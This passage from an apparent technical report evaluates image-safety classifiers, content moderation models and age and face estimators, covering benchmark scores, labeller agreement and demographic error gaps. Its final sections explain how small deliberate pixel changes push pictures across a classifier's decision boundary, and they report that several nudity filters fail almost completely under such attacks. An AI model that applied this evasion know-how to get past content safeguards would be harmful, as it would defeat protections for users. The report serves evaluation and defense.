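| Stable Diffusion filter | Stored concepts | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | Vision-language | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| MultiHeaded | Whole image | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | Whole image | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Whole image | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

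NudeNet includes both a whole-image classifier and the body-part detector. Qu and colleagues tested the classifier, so its low score doesn't show how good the detector is.

Sexual content was one of the two easiest categories for classifiers to detect, while the best classifier scored only 0.53 on hate. Training data explains some of the differences in how well classifiers did on real and generated pictures. NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real pictures and did worse on generated ones, where they often missed nudity in an artistic style. MultiHeaded, trained only on generated pictures, did better on those.

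### How the rule changes the score

Google's ShieldGemma team relabelled the UnsafeBench pictures in the relevant categories under their own, narrower policy before testing their model on them. Many pictures previously labelled unsafe became acceptable. On the relabelled sexual pictures, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64%, compared with 89% on the team's own synthetic test set.

Part of that gap may come from a lower share of violations. In the team's own set, 39% of the pictures were violations, and the published precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged about 8% of the acceptable ones. If only 10% were violations, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 68%.

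The team also ran LlavaGuard twice on their own set, once with its original policy and prompt format and once with Google's. On sexual content, switching to Google's policy and format raised precision from 48% to 67% and recall from 93% to 99%. Some of LlavaGuard's apparent mistakes under its original policy were probably correct applications of a different rule, though the change of format may also have contributed to the improvement.

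Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the model and the benchmark have the same names. Song and colleagues report an F1 of 0.39 or 0.48 on UnsafeBench for the guard model GuardReasoner-VL, depending on its size. *SingGuard* (2026) reports 0.84. Different instructions to the model or a different way of counting its answers could produce a gap like that.

Song and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing whether a verdict changes when it should. Their benchmark combines 265 images and 28 policies in seven categories of risk into 2,000 test cases. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a nude picture that a family-safe policy blocks. Their policy shift score (PSS) is the share of pairs of policies requiring different verdicts on the same image for which the model gets both verdicts right. The score is averaged over groups of cases with the same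 image and type of risk. A model that always gives the same verdict on an image scores zero, while random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Accuracy | PSS | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 72% | 0.16 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 51% | 6.0 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 46% | 1.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 19% | 1.1 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 2% | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 51% | 5% | 0.13 s |

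Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 almost never got both answers right. This was to be expected of Llama Guard 4, but Google presents ShieldGemma 2 as accepting customised policies. However, Google says it fine-tuned ShieldGemma 2 only for its three default policies.

PolicyShiftGuard had an advantage in half of the test because it had trained on the same family of policies. On policies it hadn't seen, its accuracy fell to 70%, below Gemini's 78%, though its PSS was still higher than Gemini's. Many models did better on nudity and violence than on risks such as privacy, so these averages may understate how well the models handle nudity.

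### ModerationBench

The newest benchmark, from September 2026, uses 4,000 real posts that Majumdar and colleagues collected from Bluesky. A quarter were chosen at random, a quarter were posts that Bluesky had labelled, and a quarter were similar posts without labels. The rest came from verified organisations and were used to check for wrongful flags. People judged 35% of the similar but unlabelled posts to be violations.

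The results for the random posts are the closest to everyday use. All the models in this table had Bluesky's policy in their instructions.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |
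| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |

Only 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were violations, so catching or missing one changes recall by about four percentage points. The scores also cover everything from pornography to rudeness, in both text and pictures, so they don't measure performance on sexual images alone. Bluesky's recall for sexual images may well be higher than its overall 12%, because Hive checks pictures while people apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

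With so few violations, even Gemini 3.5 was wrong about nearly half of the posts it flagged.

The specialised safety models did worse than the general models they came from. Llama Guard 4, fine-tuned from Llama 4, had an F1 little more than half as high as Llama 4's. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts. Its developers had reported an average F1 of 84% on three image-safety benchmarks, the highest of any model they compared, but those benchmarks contain far more violations than ordinary traffic does.

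### How far people agree

All of these scores treat human or machine labels as the truth, and people often disagree about them. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For ModerationBench, two researchers labelled all 4,000 posts and disagreed on 314, so they agreed 92% of the time. Since about 30% of the posts were violations, two people guessing at that rate would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.81, which is high. The researchers had first practised on 100 posts and written down rules for borderline cases. Most of their disagreements were about rude, intolerant or threatening posts, which suggests that people who follow the same rules agree fairly well on sexual content.

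Labellers agreed less on UnsafeBench, with a kappa of 0.47. Given the mix of labels, that corresponds to two labellers agreeing on roughly two-thirds of the pictures. Some disagreements were about whether a picture was clear enough to judge.

Disagreement among labelers limits the score a classifier can get. Suppose that 60% of people would call a picture sexual. A panel of three that votes by majority would call it sexual about 65% of the time, and a second panel would reach the same verdict as the first only 54% of the time. On pictures like this, even the best possible classifier would match the panel's labels only 65% of the time. If one picture in ten were like this and everyone agreed on the rest, the best possible classifier would be 96.5% accurate on average.

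Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labelling in their own test limits the accuracy models can reach on clear-cut images. The small and large versions of LlavaGuard reached 93% and 94% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe images) on those images, and 84% and 88% on images near the boundary. Inconsistent labelling is a plausible explanation for the remaining errors on clear-cut images, but the two models learned from the same training data and may simply share its gaps.

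The limit on a classifier's score can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. A classifier that always predicted the majority view would match a panel's labels more often than a typical member of the public would. A classifier could also learn the habits of the people who labelled both the training and the test images, which would raise its score without improving its performance on a real service.

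On the benchmark by Song and colleagues, people doing the same task as the models got 88% right on one half and 90% on the other. Once models score near this level, a lead of one or two points on a benchmark means little. Some mismatches between classifiers and people also reflect different levels of tolerance for sexual content. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared several classifiers with human labels and recommended boundaries that operators can adjust.

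### What a written policy gains and costs

A written policy lets an operator state exceptions that depend on context, such as nudity in medical teaching, and change them without training a new model. In an example from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the paper's model allows a sexual picture under a policy that permits such content but still blocks pictures that break other rules.

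Models also classify posts better when they are given more detailed policies. Majumdar and colleagues compared short definitions of Bluesky's labels with fuller versions that explained what each label covers and excludes. The fuller versions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing the models past decisions instead of written details worked about as well for the best models, but was much slower.

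The longer policy slowed Gemma 4 by only about a fifth, from 61 posts a minute with the short definitions to 49. Letting a model reason at length before it answers slows it far more. In tests by Song and colleagues, reasoning raised the accuracy of one version of Qwen3.5 from 60% to 67% but increased its time per image from 0.12 seconds to 13.1 seconds. At that speed, a service with a million images a day would need about 150 copies of the model running constantly instead of two, if each copy handled one image at a time.

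The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Qu and colleagues tested three prompts on GPT-4V. Asking it only to classify the image as safe or unsafe gave an F1 of 0.61 across all categories. Adding the definitions raised this to 0.68, and also telling the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images raised it to 0.71. They chose to ask all three questions about each image and take the majority verdict, which triples the cost.

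Newer models may be more consistent. In the ModerationBench tests, changing the amount of policy detail changed 4–5% of a model's verdicts, though that is still more than the share of random posts that broke a rule.

Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemma 4 often labelled adult pictures "sexual" where Qwen3.5 labelled them "porn". Two of the researchers reviewed such cases and preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time, but only 62% when the choice was between "porn" and the label for sexual drawings. Across all the disagreements between the two models, the reviewers' agreement with each other was low, with a kappa of 0.27. A company that switches models may therefore change how its policy is applied, even if the wording stays the same.

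## Whose images are misjudged more often

A classifier can be accurate on average and still make many of its mistakes on a few groups of people. A demographic difference is a gap between two groups' error rates when the same software applies the same threshold to both.

Averages can hide such gaps. Suppose software overestimates everyone's age by three years in one group and underestimates it by three years in another. The MAE is three years for both groups. But with a challenge age of 20, the software would pass every 17-year-old in the first group as an adult and none in the second, and it would challenge every 22-year-old in the second group and none in the first.

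Hanaoka and colleagues tested an age estimator that the American company ROC submitted in 2023, using immigration-office portraits of 14- to 17-year-olds. Its mean absolute error was similar for boys (4.2 years) and girls (4.6 years), but at a challenge age of 25, it wrongly passed 4.1% of the boys and 7.3% of the girls as 25 or older.

### Seventeen-year-olds in twelve groups

Hanaoka and colleagues also divide the 17-year-olds by sex and by six regions of birth. The table covers four of these twelve groups and gives the share that five algorithms estimated to be 25 or older in the August 2025 results.

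| Algorithm | Average of all 12 groups | Girls, East Africa | Boys, East Africa | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, July 2025 | 2.4% | 7% | 0.3% | 2% | 0% |
| Czech Technical University, June 2024 | 14.8% | 46% | 17% | 4% | 3% |
| CyberLink, March 2025 | 14.9% | 28% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Dermalog, January 2025 | 15.2% | 11% | 7% | 31% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology, October 2023 | 35.3% | 39% | 76% | 12% | 6% |

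The Czech, CyberLink and Dermalog entries have almost the same average, so a company that compared only averages would miss large regional differences between the Czech and Dermalog software. A girl born in East Africa was about four times as likely to pass with the Czech software as with Dermalog's, while a girl born in Eastern Europe was about eight times as likely to pass with Dermalog's as with the Czech software.

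Regula's algorithm was among the best overall, yet it passed girls born in East Africa about 23 times as often as boys born there. That ratio is rough because each group has between 316 and 1,563 photographs, so the boys' rate of 0.3% represents between one and five boys. The 95% intervals are about 5% to 9% for the girls and 0% to 0.6% for the boys, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Of the 33 algorithms, 25 gave girls born in West Africa the highest pass rate of the twelve groups, and 25 gave boys born in Eastern Europe the lowest. Thirty passed a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17, although that sample isn't balanced by age. NIST saw higher errors for female faces in 2014 too, and says the reasons are unknown.

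The exceptions are large, however. Both Dermalog entries did worst on girls born in Eastern Europe. Neurotechnology's 2023 entry passed 84% of boys and 64% of girls born in West Africa. An operator therefore can't assume the usual pattern holds for the software it has bought.

Picture quality can reverse a gap between groups. On the portraits, an entry from the Portuguese company Youverse passed 2.6% of boys and 5.1% of girls aged 14 to 17. On the border webcam pictures, it passed 24.8% of boys and 14.3% of girls. A gap measured on portraits is therefore weak evidence of the gap on pictures that need moderation.

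A limit on the average error rate protects some groups less than others. Eighteen of the 33 algorithms passed no more than 10% of 17-year-olds on average, but only four (Cognitec's, Regula's and both of Idemia's) stayed within 10% in every group.

### Minors who pass and adults who are stopped

If software overestimates the ages of a group, more of its minors pass as adults, but fewer of its young adults are asked to prove their age. Dermalog's January 2025 entry passed 39% of 18-year-old women born in Eastern Europe and 8% of 18-year-old men born in East Asia. Girls born in Eastern Europe therefore lose protection, while young men born in East Asia have to prove their age more often. They can't easily do that in a moderation system, so it is more likely to block their lawful pictures.

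A low error rate for adults can be a bad sign for minors. Biometric Update reports that Onfido, an algorithm that the company Entrust submitted in 2026, wrongly challenged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. The software may judge women's ages more accurately, or it may overestimate female ages, which would make it more likely to mistake girls for adults.

The gaps seem to be narrowing. In May 2026, Biometric Update reported that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. The Slovak company Innovatrics had cut its MAE for East Africans of both sexes to below 3.5 years, and Cognitec had reduced its error for East African women. But these are average errors, so they don't measure how many fewer minors now pass as adults.

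Whether a gap has narrowed can also depend on how one measures it. Yoti's 2023 entry passed 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys aged 14 to 17, and its July 2025 entry passed 5.6% and 0.8%. The absolute gap fell from 7.8 to 4.8 percentage points, but the relative gap hardly changed, with girls still about seven times as likely as boys to pass. The absolute figure matters more to a service working out how many girls it will fail to protect.

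### Why NIST uses region of birth

Many studies of bias in face software sort people by skin tone, often on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Hanaoka and colleagues decided against this. Dermatologists devised the scale to describe how easily skin burns in the sun, and it isn't an accurate measure of pigment. Reading it from a photograph adds more error, because the colour of the light and the camera's settings affect how dark the skin looks. Skin tone is also only one of the features a neural network can use, along with cheekbones, jaws, noses and eyelids.

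NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It selected 34 countries and grouped them into six regions, leaving out places such as Britain, France and the United States, where many people have ancestors from other continents. The mugshots have race labels, but NIST considers them unreliable.

Region of birth is a crude category too. "West Africa" includes Nigeria, which has many ethnic groups. The results also don't directly measure how software treats Black Americans or British Asians. But they show that a scale from light to dark skin would have missed much of the variation. For example, Neurotechnology's July 2024 entry did worst on boys born in East Asia (37%), compared with 10% for boys born in West Africa and 6% for those born in Eastern Europe.

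People's labels of race can be unreliable. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), 19 people sorted faces into racial groups. They identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. An audit that relied on such labels could obscure a real difference in error rates between those groups.

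### False matches by sex, age and region

Relative gaps can be even larger when software compares faces to identify people. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST set one threshold for each algorithm that produced an overall false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 33,000. It then measured the FMR separately for 50 groups, comparing people only with others of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses the March 2025 results. The top algorithm's false match rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for East European men aged 35 to 50, or roughly 1 in 50 compared with 1 in 15,000. Even the men's rate was about twice the overall rate, presumably because the overall rate includes easier pairs.

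Comparing the two most extreme groups exaggerates the typical gap. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for East Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. Singal reported that these disparities persisted in September 2026.

Some of the difference may come from the test. The Federation of American Scientists notes that error rates for small groups are noisy and that cameras and lighting differ between countries. Clerks may also put the wrong name on photographs more often in some countries than in others, which can make two pictures of one person look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. He has far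 more experience with working systems than most critics, but his company has an interest in the answer. A factor of 23 seems too large for record-keeping errors alone to explain.

Searching a gallery widens these gaps. If a gallery holds 100 people from the searched person's own group and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 0.7% at an FMR of 1 in 15,000 and 87% at 1 in 50. A real search would use a stricter threshold, but the gap between groups could remain. A guardrail that protects well-known Nigerian actresses will probably block edits to ordinary Nigerian women's photographs of themselves more often than a similar guardrail for Polish actors would block edits to ordinary Polish men's.

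According to NIST, false matches mostly come from similar anatomy and happen even with perfect photographs. Close relatives inherit similar bones and features, so software is more likely to confuse two sisters than two strangers. People from one region also tend to share more ancestry than people from different continents. A network trained on few faces from that region may not have learned which details tell them apart.

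NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects found more false matches among children and the elderly. Children's faces have similar proportions, with small noses and rounded cheeks, and lack the lines and marks that help distinguish adults. Training data probably also contributes, because many face collections consist of celebrities, few of whom are children. A guardrail meant to identify a particular child could therefore match a sibling or classmate instead.

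Missed matches vary much less between groups than false matches do, so a group with more false matches isn't necessarily less likely to be recognised. Its members mainly face wrongful refusals or, in other settings, accusations. Poor photography causes many missed matches. A camera may underexpose dark skin, overexpose fair skin, or point at the wrong angle for someone very tall or short.

By March 2026, police in the United States had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, mostly of Black people. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid had installed it mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so customers there would have faced more errors even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

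### Women's bodies and sexual-content scores

With sexual content, part of the gap comes from the rules. Many services forbid a bare female chest but allow a bare male one, so a classifier that flags more topless women than topless men is applying the rule correctly. To find the classifier's own bias, an auditor has to compare pictures that the rule treats alike, such as a man and a woman in similar underwear.

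In 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann compared, for the Guardian, how tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon rated photographs of women and men. Microsoft's tool gave a photograph of two women in underwear a 96% score for "racy" content and one of two men in underwear 14%. A service with a blocking threshold between those scores would block only the photograph of the women.

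Mauro also photographed himself bare-chested. Microsoft's tool scored that picture at 22%, but the score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, although the bra covered more of his skin. The tool had evidently learned to treat the garment as a sign of sexual content. These examples concern products from 2023 and do not establish error rates. Measuring the size of the gap would require many matched pairs of images with the same clothing, pose and setting.

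The mix of training pictures can produce this bias even if every label is right. Suppose that 10% of training pictures are sexual, and that women appear in 90% of the sexual pictures and 50% of the others, with men in the rest. Based on the person's sex alone, a classifier should give a picture of a woman a 17% chance of being sexual and a picture of a man a 2% chance. Those estimates are correct for the training pictures, but they are unfair to a woman in a holiday photograph, whose picture starts with a higher score because of other women's pictures.

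Rules that distinguish between male and female chests also require the software to judge a person's sex. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study, found that software judged sex from faces much less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A nudity detector might make similar mistakes, but the study didn't measure how often software misjudges bodies.

Most of the wrongful blocks this bias causes affect women. Those blocked include women selling swimwear, and patients and charities sharing pictures about breast cancer. The same bias may give low scores to sexual pictures of men, so a man whose former partner posts intimate pictures of him could get less protection.

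### Where the gaps come from

The best evidence that training or design matters comes from comparing versions of the same product. Between October 2023 and July 2024, the share of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa whom Neurotechnology's software passed fell from 84% to 10%, while the share for boys born in East Asia went from 36% to 37%. The test used the same faces, so the company must have changed something that mattered far more for one group than for the other. NIST doesn't look inside the software it tests, so its results can't show whether the change was in the training data.

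The gaps differ so much between products partly because developers choose their own training pictures. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western face recognition algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. It also mentions *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, an influential early collection drawn from news photographs, in which 77.5% of the images were of men.

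Wrong labels can cause a gap or create the appearance of one. If some people born in East Africa were older than their documents stated, a correct age estimate would count as an error. But this can't explain most of the 46% pass rate for the Czech entry, because Idemia's newer entry passed only 3% of the same group, with the same recorded birth dates.

Real differences between faces probably matter too. Faces mature at different rates, and makeup might make some 17-year-old girls look older. That would fit the higher pass rates for girls, but NIST's results can't confirm it. With a single threshold, a small shift in estimated age causes a large difference in pass rates, because only the highest estimates cross it.

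When a system searches for a face in a gallery of stored photos, the mix of people in the gallery can widen the gap in error rates between groups. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's face recognition software had matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots, and that a disproportionate number of those members were people of colour. Amazon replied that the mix of people in the gallery might have caused this, and that the test had used the default threshold of 80% instead of the 99% it recommended for police work. Both objections are reasonable, but a buyer who keeps the default settings will get the same errors.

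### Different measures of fairness disagree

To say that one product is fairer than another, one has to choose a measure. Hanaoka and colleagues summarise the spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = (average difference between two groups' error rates) / (2 × average error rate)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all groups have the same error rate. For two groups, it is the difference between their rates divided by twice the mean, so rates of 2% and 4% give 2 / (2 × 3), or 0.33, and rates of 20% and 40% give the same result. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm was the most equal of the 33 on 17-year-olds, with a coefficient of 0.13, but it passed between 34% and 68% of every group. Regula's was among the most unequal, at 0.59, but it had a lower error rate for every group, passing no more than 9% of any of them.

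Even when error rates are equal across groups, a flag is less likely to be correct in a group with fewer violations. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures in every group. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that are violations, is about 9% for a group in which 1 picture in 1,000 is a violation, but about 1% for a group in which 1 in 10,000 is. Making precision equal would require different error rates for the two groups.

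*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners showing that no single metric reliably measures demographic bias in face recognition. For a guardrail that protects children, the pass rate in the worst-served group is a better guide than a measure of equality between groups, as long as the operator also checks how many adults the guardrail blocks.

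### Closing the gaps

Improving the training data is the obvious remedy, but it takes more than including equal numbers of faces from each group. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but it shows the Asian and Indian faces at a larger size. Someone also has to decide which groups to balance. The Federation of American Scientists found that some leading developers had greatly reduced bias in successive versions of their face recognition software since 2018, while others had not, and a few versions were more biased than earlier ones.

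Generated faces could fill gaps in a collection, but generators are biased too. Wei and colleagues produced 56,000 portraits with eight generators, without specifying sex, race or age. In six of the generators, people who looked 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces. Young Black women made up 1.3% on average, about a quarter of what an unbiased generator would have produced. A developer can explicitly request missing groups, but an invented person has no true age for an age estimator to learn from.

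Human review won't necessarily correct these errors. Face recognition software is often more accurate than people, and it tends to make mistakes on hard cases that people also get wrong.

Raising the challenge age for everyone helps. When it rises from 25 to 28, Dermalog's January 2025 entry passes 3.7% of girls aged 14 to 17 instead of 16.7%, and 0.9% of boys instead of 3.4%. The gap between girls and boys shrinks from 13.3 to 2.8 percentage points. But the share of adults challenged rises from 12.5% to 21.0%, and many of them are men, even though the problem mostly concerns girls.

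Group-specific thresholds would partly avoid that drawback. With a challenge age of 28 for female faces and 25 for male faces, Dermalog's software would pass 3.7% of girls and 3.4% of boys. The argument for separate thresholds is that the single threshold already treats people unequally, since it makes girls about five times as likely as boys to pass as adults.

Setting separate age thresholds by sex or ethnicity raises serious objections. A woman estimated to be 26 would have to prove her age while a man with the same estimate would not, which some countries may treat as unlawful sex discrimination. Thresholds by ethnicity would require the company to infer the ethnicity of everyone it checks, which is sensitive information under European data protection law. The software would sometimes get this wrong and apply the wrong threshold. Any practical set of groups would also hide differences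 within each group. A single threshold for female faces would treat girls born in East Africa and Eastern Europe alike, although Dermalog's software passed 11% of 17-year-olds in one group and 31% in the other.

Switching software can help more than adjusting the threshold. With a challenge age of 25 for everyone, which avoids guessing anyone's sex or ethnicity, Idemia's newer entry passed 0.9% of girls and 0.2% of boys aged 14 to 17 and challenged 14.0% of adults. Both minors and adults fared better than with Dermalog's software at a challenge age of 28. Idemia's entry still passed girls more often than boys, and it passed 7% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa.

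## How ordinary changes and deliberate edits alter the scores

A classifier can give two pictures of the same person quite different scores because of the camera, the lighting, a pair of glasses or the style of the picture. Someone can also deliberately edit a picture to get a different result, sometimes so slightly that a person wouldn't notice.

### Webcams, glasses and small faces

NIST tested age estimators on office portraits and on webcam pictures from border crossings. The border pictures are less controlled, with heads turned up to 45 degrees and some faces too dark. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) for people aged 18 to 24, from the August 2025 results of Hanaoka and colleagues.

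| Algorithm | Office portraits | Border webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Jumio | 3.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Dermalog, November 2023 | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Yoti, July 2025 | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Regula | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Idemia, June 2025 | 2.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Viante.AI | 5.0 years | 4.1 years |

Of the 33 algorithms, 22 did worse on the webcam pictures, nine did better and two did equally well. A modest rise in the average error can accompany a much larger rise in the number of minors who pass. Youverse's mean absolute error rose by about half, from 3.1 to 4.7 years, but the share of under-age boys who passed at a challenge age of 25 rose more than ninefold.

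These averages exclude pictures that the software couldn't process. Jumio's algorithm failed on 4.3% of the webcam pictures, compared with 0.2% of the portraits. A guardrail needs a rule for such pictures, because they would all get through if it treated a missing estimate as a sign that no minor was present.

Small faces contain less detail. NIST measures face size by the number of pixels between the pupils, which averages 38 in the border pictures. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST now also breaks down mugshot errors by this distance. Yoti's chief executive cites an MAE of 1.71 years for his company's newest entry, but that figure covers only white men aged 18 to 30 whose pupils were 120 to 199 pixels apart. A face in the background of a holiday photograph may be far smaller.

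Face size is not the only thing that affects accuracy, however. In NIST's visa pictures from Mexico, the pupils are 69 pixels apart on average, yet 17 of the 33 algorithms did worse on them than on the border pictures. The two sets also show different people, and some of the visa pictures are photographs of paper prints.

NIST measured the effect of glasses using border officers' photos of the same travellers with and without them. Four of the six algorithms in the first round made larger errors for both men and women when they wore glasses. NIST did not test cosmetics or disguises, which might change the estimates more.

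For head angle, NIST films people as they turn their heads to each side. It compares the estimate for each frame with the average for frames in which the person faces the camera, and fits a simple formula:

difference in years = u · sin(angle)

The number u is the difference the formula implies for a full profile. If u were 6 years, turning the head 30 degrees would typically shift the estimate by 3 years. But the test covers only 29 people, who rarely turned more than 60 degrees, so it provides little evidence about faces in profile. NIST also hasn't worked out how much of the error on webcam pictures comes from head angle and how much from blur or poor exposure.

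In face recognition, at least, operators cannot always use image-quality scores to identify pictures whose results they should distrust. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that poor scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency.

### The same face on different days

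Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits show how much age estimates can vary between similar photos of the same person. He holds the camera the same way each time, and from 2009 to 2015 he used one camera model, but the room, the light, his hair and his clothes vary. He is only one day older in each picture, yet the algorithms' estimates changed by an average of 0.95 to 3.1 years from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. Over the whole series, the standard deviation of the error was more than two years for 32 of the 33 algorithms, and 5.1 years for the least consistent one.

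Age estimates for the same person can vary even within a minute. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,688 frames of a 60-second phone video of NIST's Patrick Grother. The estimates varied considerably while he sat almost still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They also tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

This variation matters most for people whose estimates fall near the threshold. Suppose a 17-year-old's estimates average 23, with a standard deviation of two years. With a challenge age of 25, about one photograph in six would pass as an adult's. Averaging several estimates would help, but a generator usually has only one picture of the person.

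### Pictures unlike the training pictures

Domain shift is a difference between the pictures a classifier was trained on and those it later scores. A nudity classifier trained on photographs may learn to rely on fine skin texture and soft shadows. A drawing of a nude may have flat colours and hard outlines instead, so it can score low even though any person would recognise the subject.

Qu and colleagues found that the generated pictures in UnsafeBench tended to be noisier and more complex than the real ones. On violent images, the classifier Q16 had an F1 score of 0.69 for real pictures and 0.61 for generated ones, and GPT-4V's score fell from 0.77 to 0.71. The Stable Diffusion filter and some other sexual-content classifiers also did worse on generated pictures. But the real and generated pictures differed in content, which could explain some of the drop. Qu and colleagues therefore made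 stylised versions of photographs that three classifiers had judged correctly, and discarded any version whose content had changed. Accuracy generally fell as the style became less photographic, though they had only 17 originals.

An age estimator's error can also rise sharply on one type of photo. An entry from Brno University of Technology had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.8 years on mugshots, 3.2 on border pictures and 3.7 on office portraits, but 10.5 on visa pictures. Its median error on the visa pictures was 10.9 years, so it was far off for most people, not just a few. Other algorithms had an MAE of about 3 years on the same pictures.

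The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on pictures of the new kind. This worked well for AIDE, a detector of generated images, but the gain may not extend to other datasets. Qu and colleagues trained two classifiers, a small layer added to CLIP and the vision-language model LLaVA, on four-fifths of UnsafeBench. They tested both on the remaining fifth, then on five other datasets.

| Classifier | F1, rest of UnsafeBench | Average F1, outside collections |
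|---|---|---|
| CLIP with an added layer | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Retrained LLaVA | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4V, not retrained | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Of these classifiers, the one that scored best on UnsafeBench did worst on the outside collections. GPT-4V, without retraining, did almost as well on those collections as the retrained LLaVA.

### Why a small deliberate change can move a score

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose a slight change to any one of them can move a classifier's score by at most 0.000005. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, they can add up to about 0.75, enough to lower it from 0.9 to 0.15. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, typically totalling about 0.002. This is why a deliberate change can alter the classifier's decision when random noise of the same size does not. Real networks are more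 complicated than this sum, but they show the same effect.

Such changes work because classifiers rely partly on features that people don't use. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with CLIP in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They searched for pictures whose embeddings nearly matched that of a given photograph. For the standard version of CLIP, the pictures they found looked like noise to a person.

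A picture that starts close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, is also easier to push across it. Qu and colleagues found that the pictures whose classifications changed generally had lower confidence scores to begin with. Generated pictures tended to have lower confidence scores than real ones, which probably helps explain why most of the classifiers were less robust on them.

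### Robust accuracy

Qu and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of altered pictures that a classifier still judges correctly, counting only pictures it judged correctly before the change. A classifier that judges 80% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 50% therefore judges only 40% of all pictures correctly both before and after the change.

Four tests changed each colour value by at most 1% of its range. One used random noise, and the other three used changes calculated to cause a mistake. The table gives the robust accuracy, on real pictures, of six classifiers that cover sexual content. The results also include the other kinds of unsafe content that each classifier covers.

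| Classifier | Random noise | Average of all four tests | Worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 72.5% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 56.3% | 16.3% |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 99.9% | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0% | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| NudeNet | 100.0% | 29.9% | 0.0% |

The averages are misleading because they include random noise, which hardly affected most of the classifiers. Someone trying to cause a mistake would choose the most effective change, so the worst test result is a better guide. By that measure, the four conventional classifiers had almost no resistance. The two vision-language models did better, but even LLaVA got more than half of the pictures wrong.

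Six of the seven classifiers in the study had a lower average on generated pictures. MultiHeaded's fell from 50.7% to 40.8% even though its developers had trained it only on generated pictures, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the drop.

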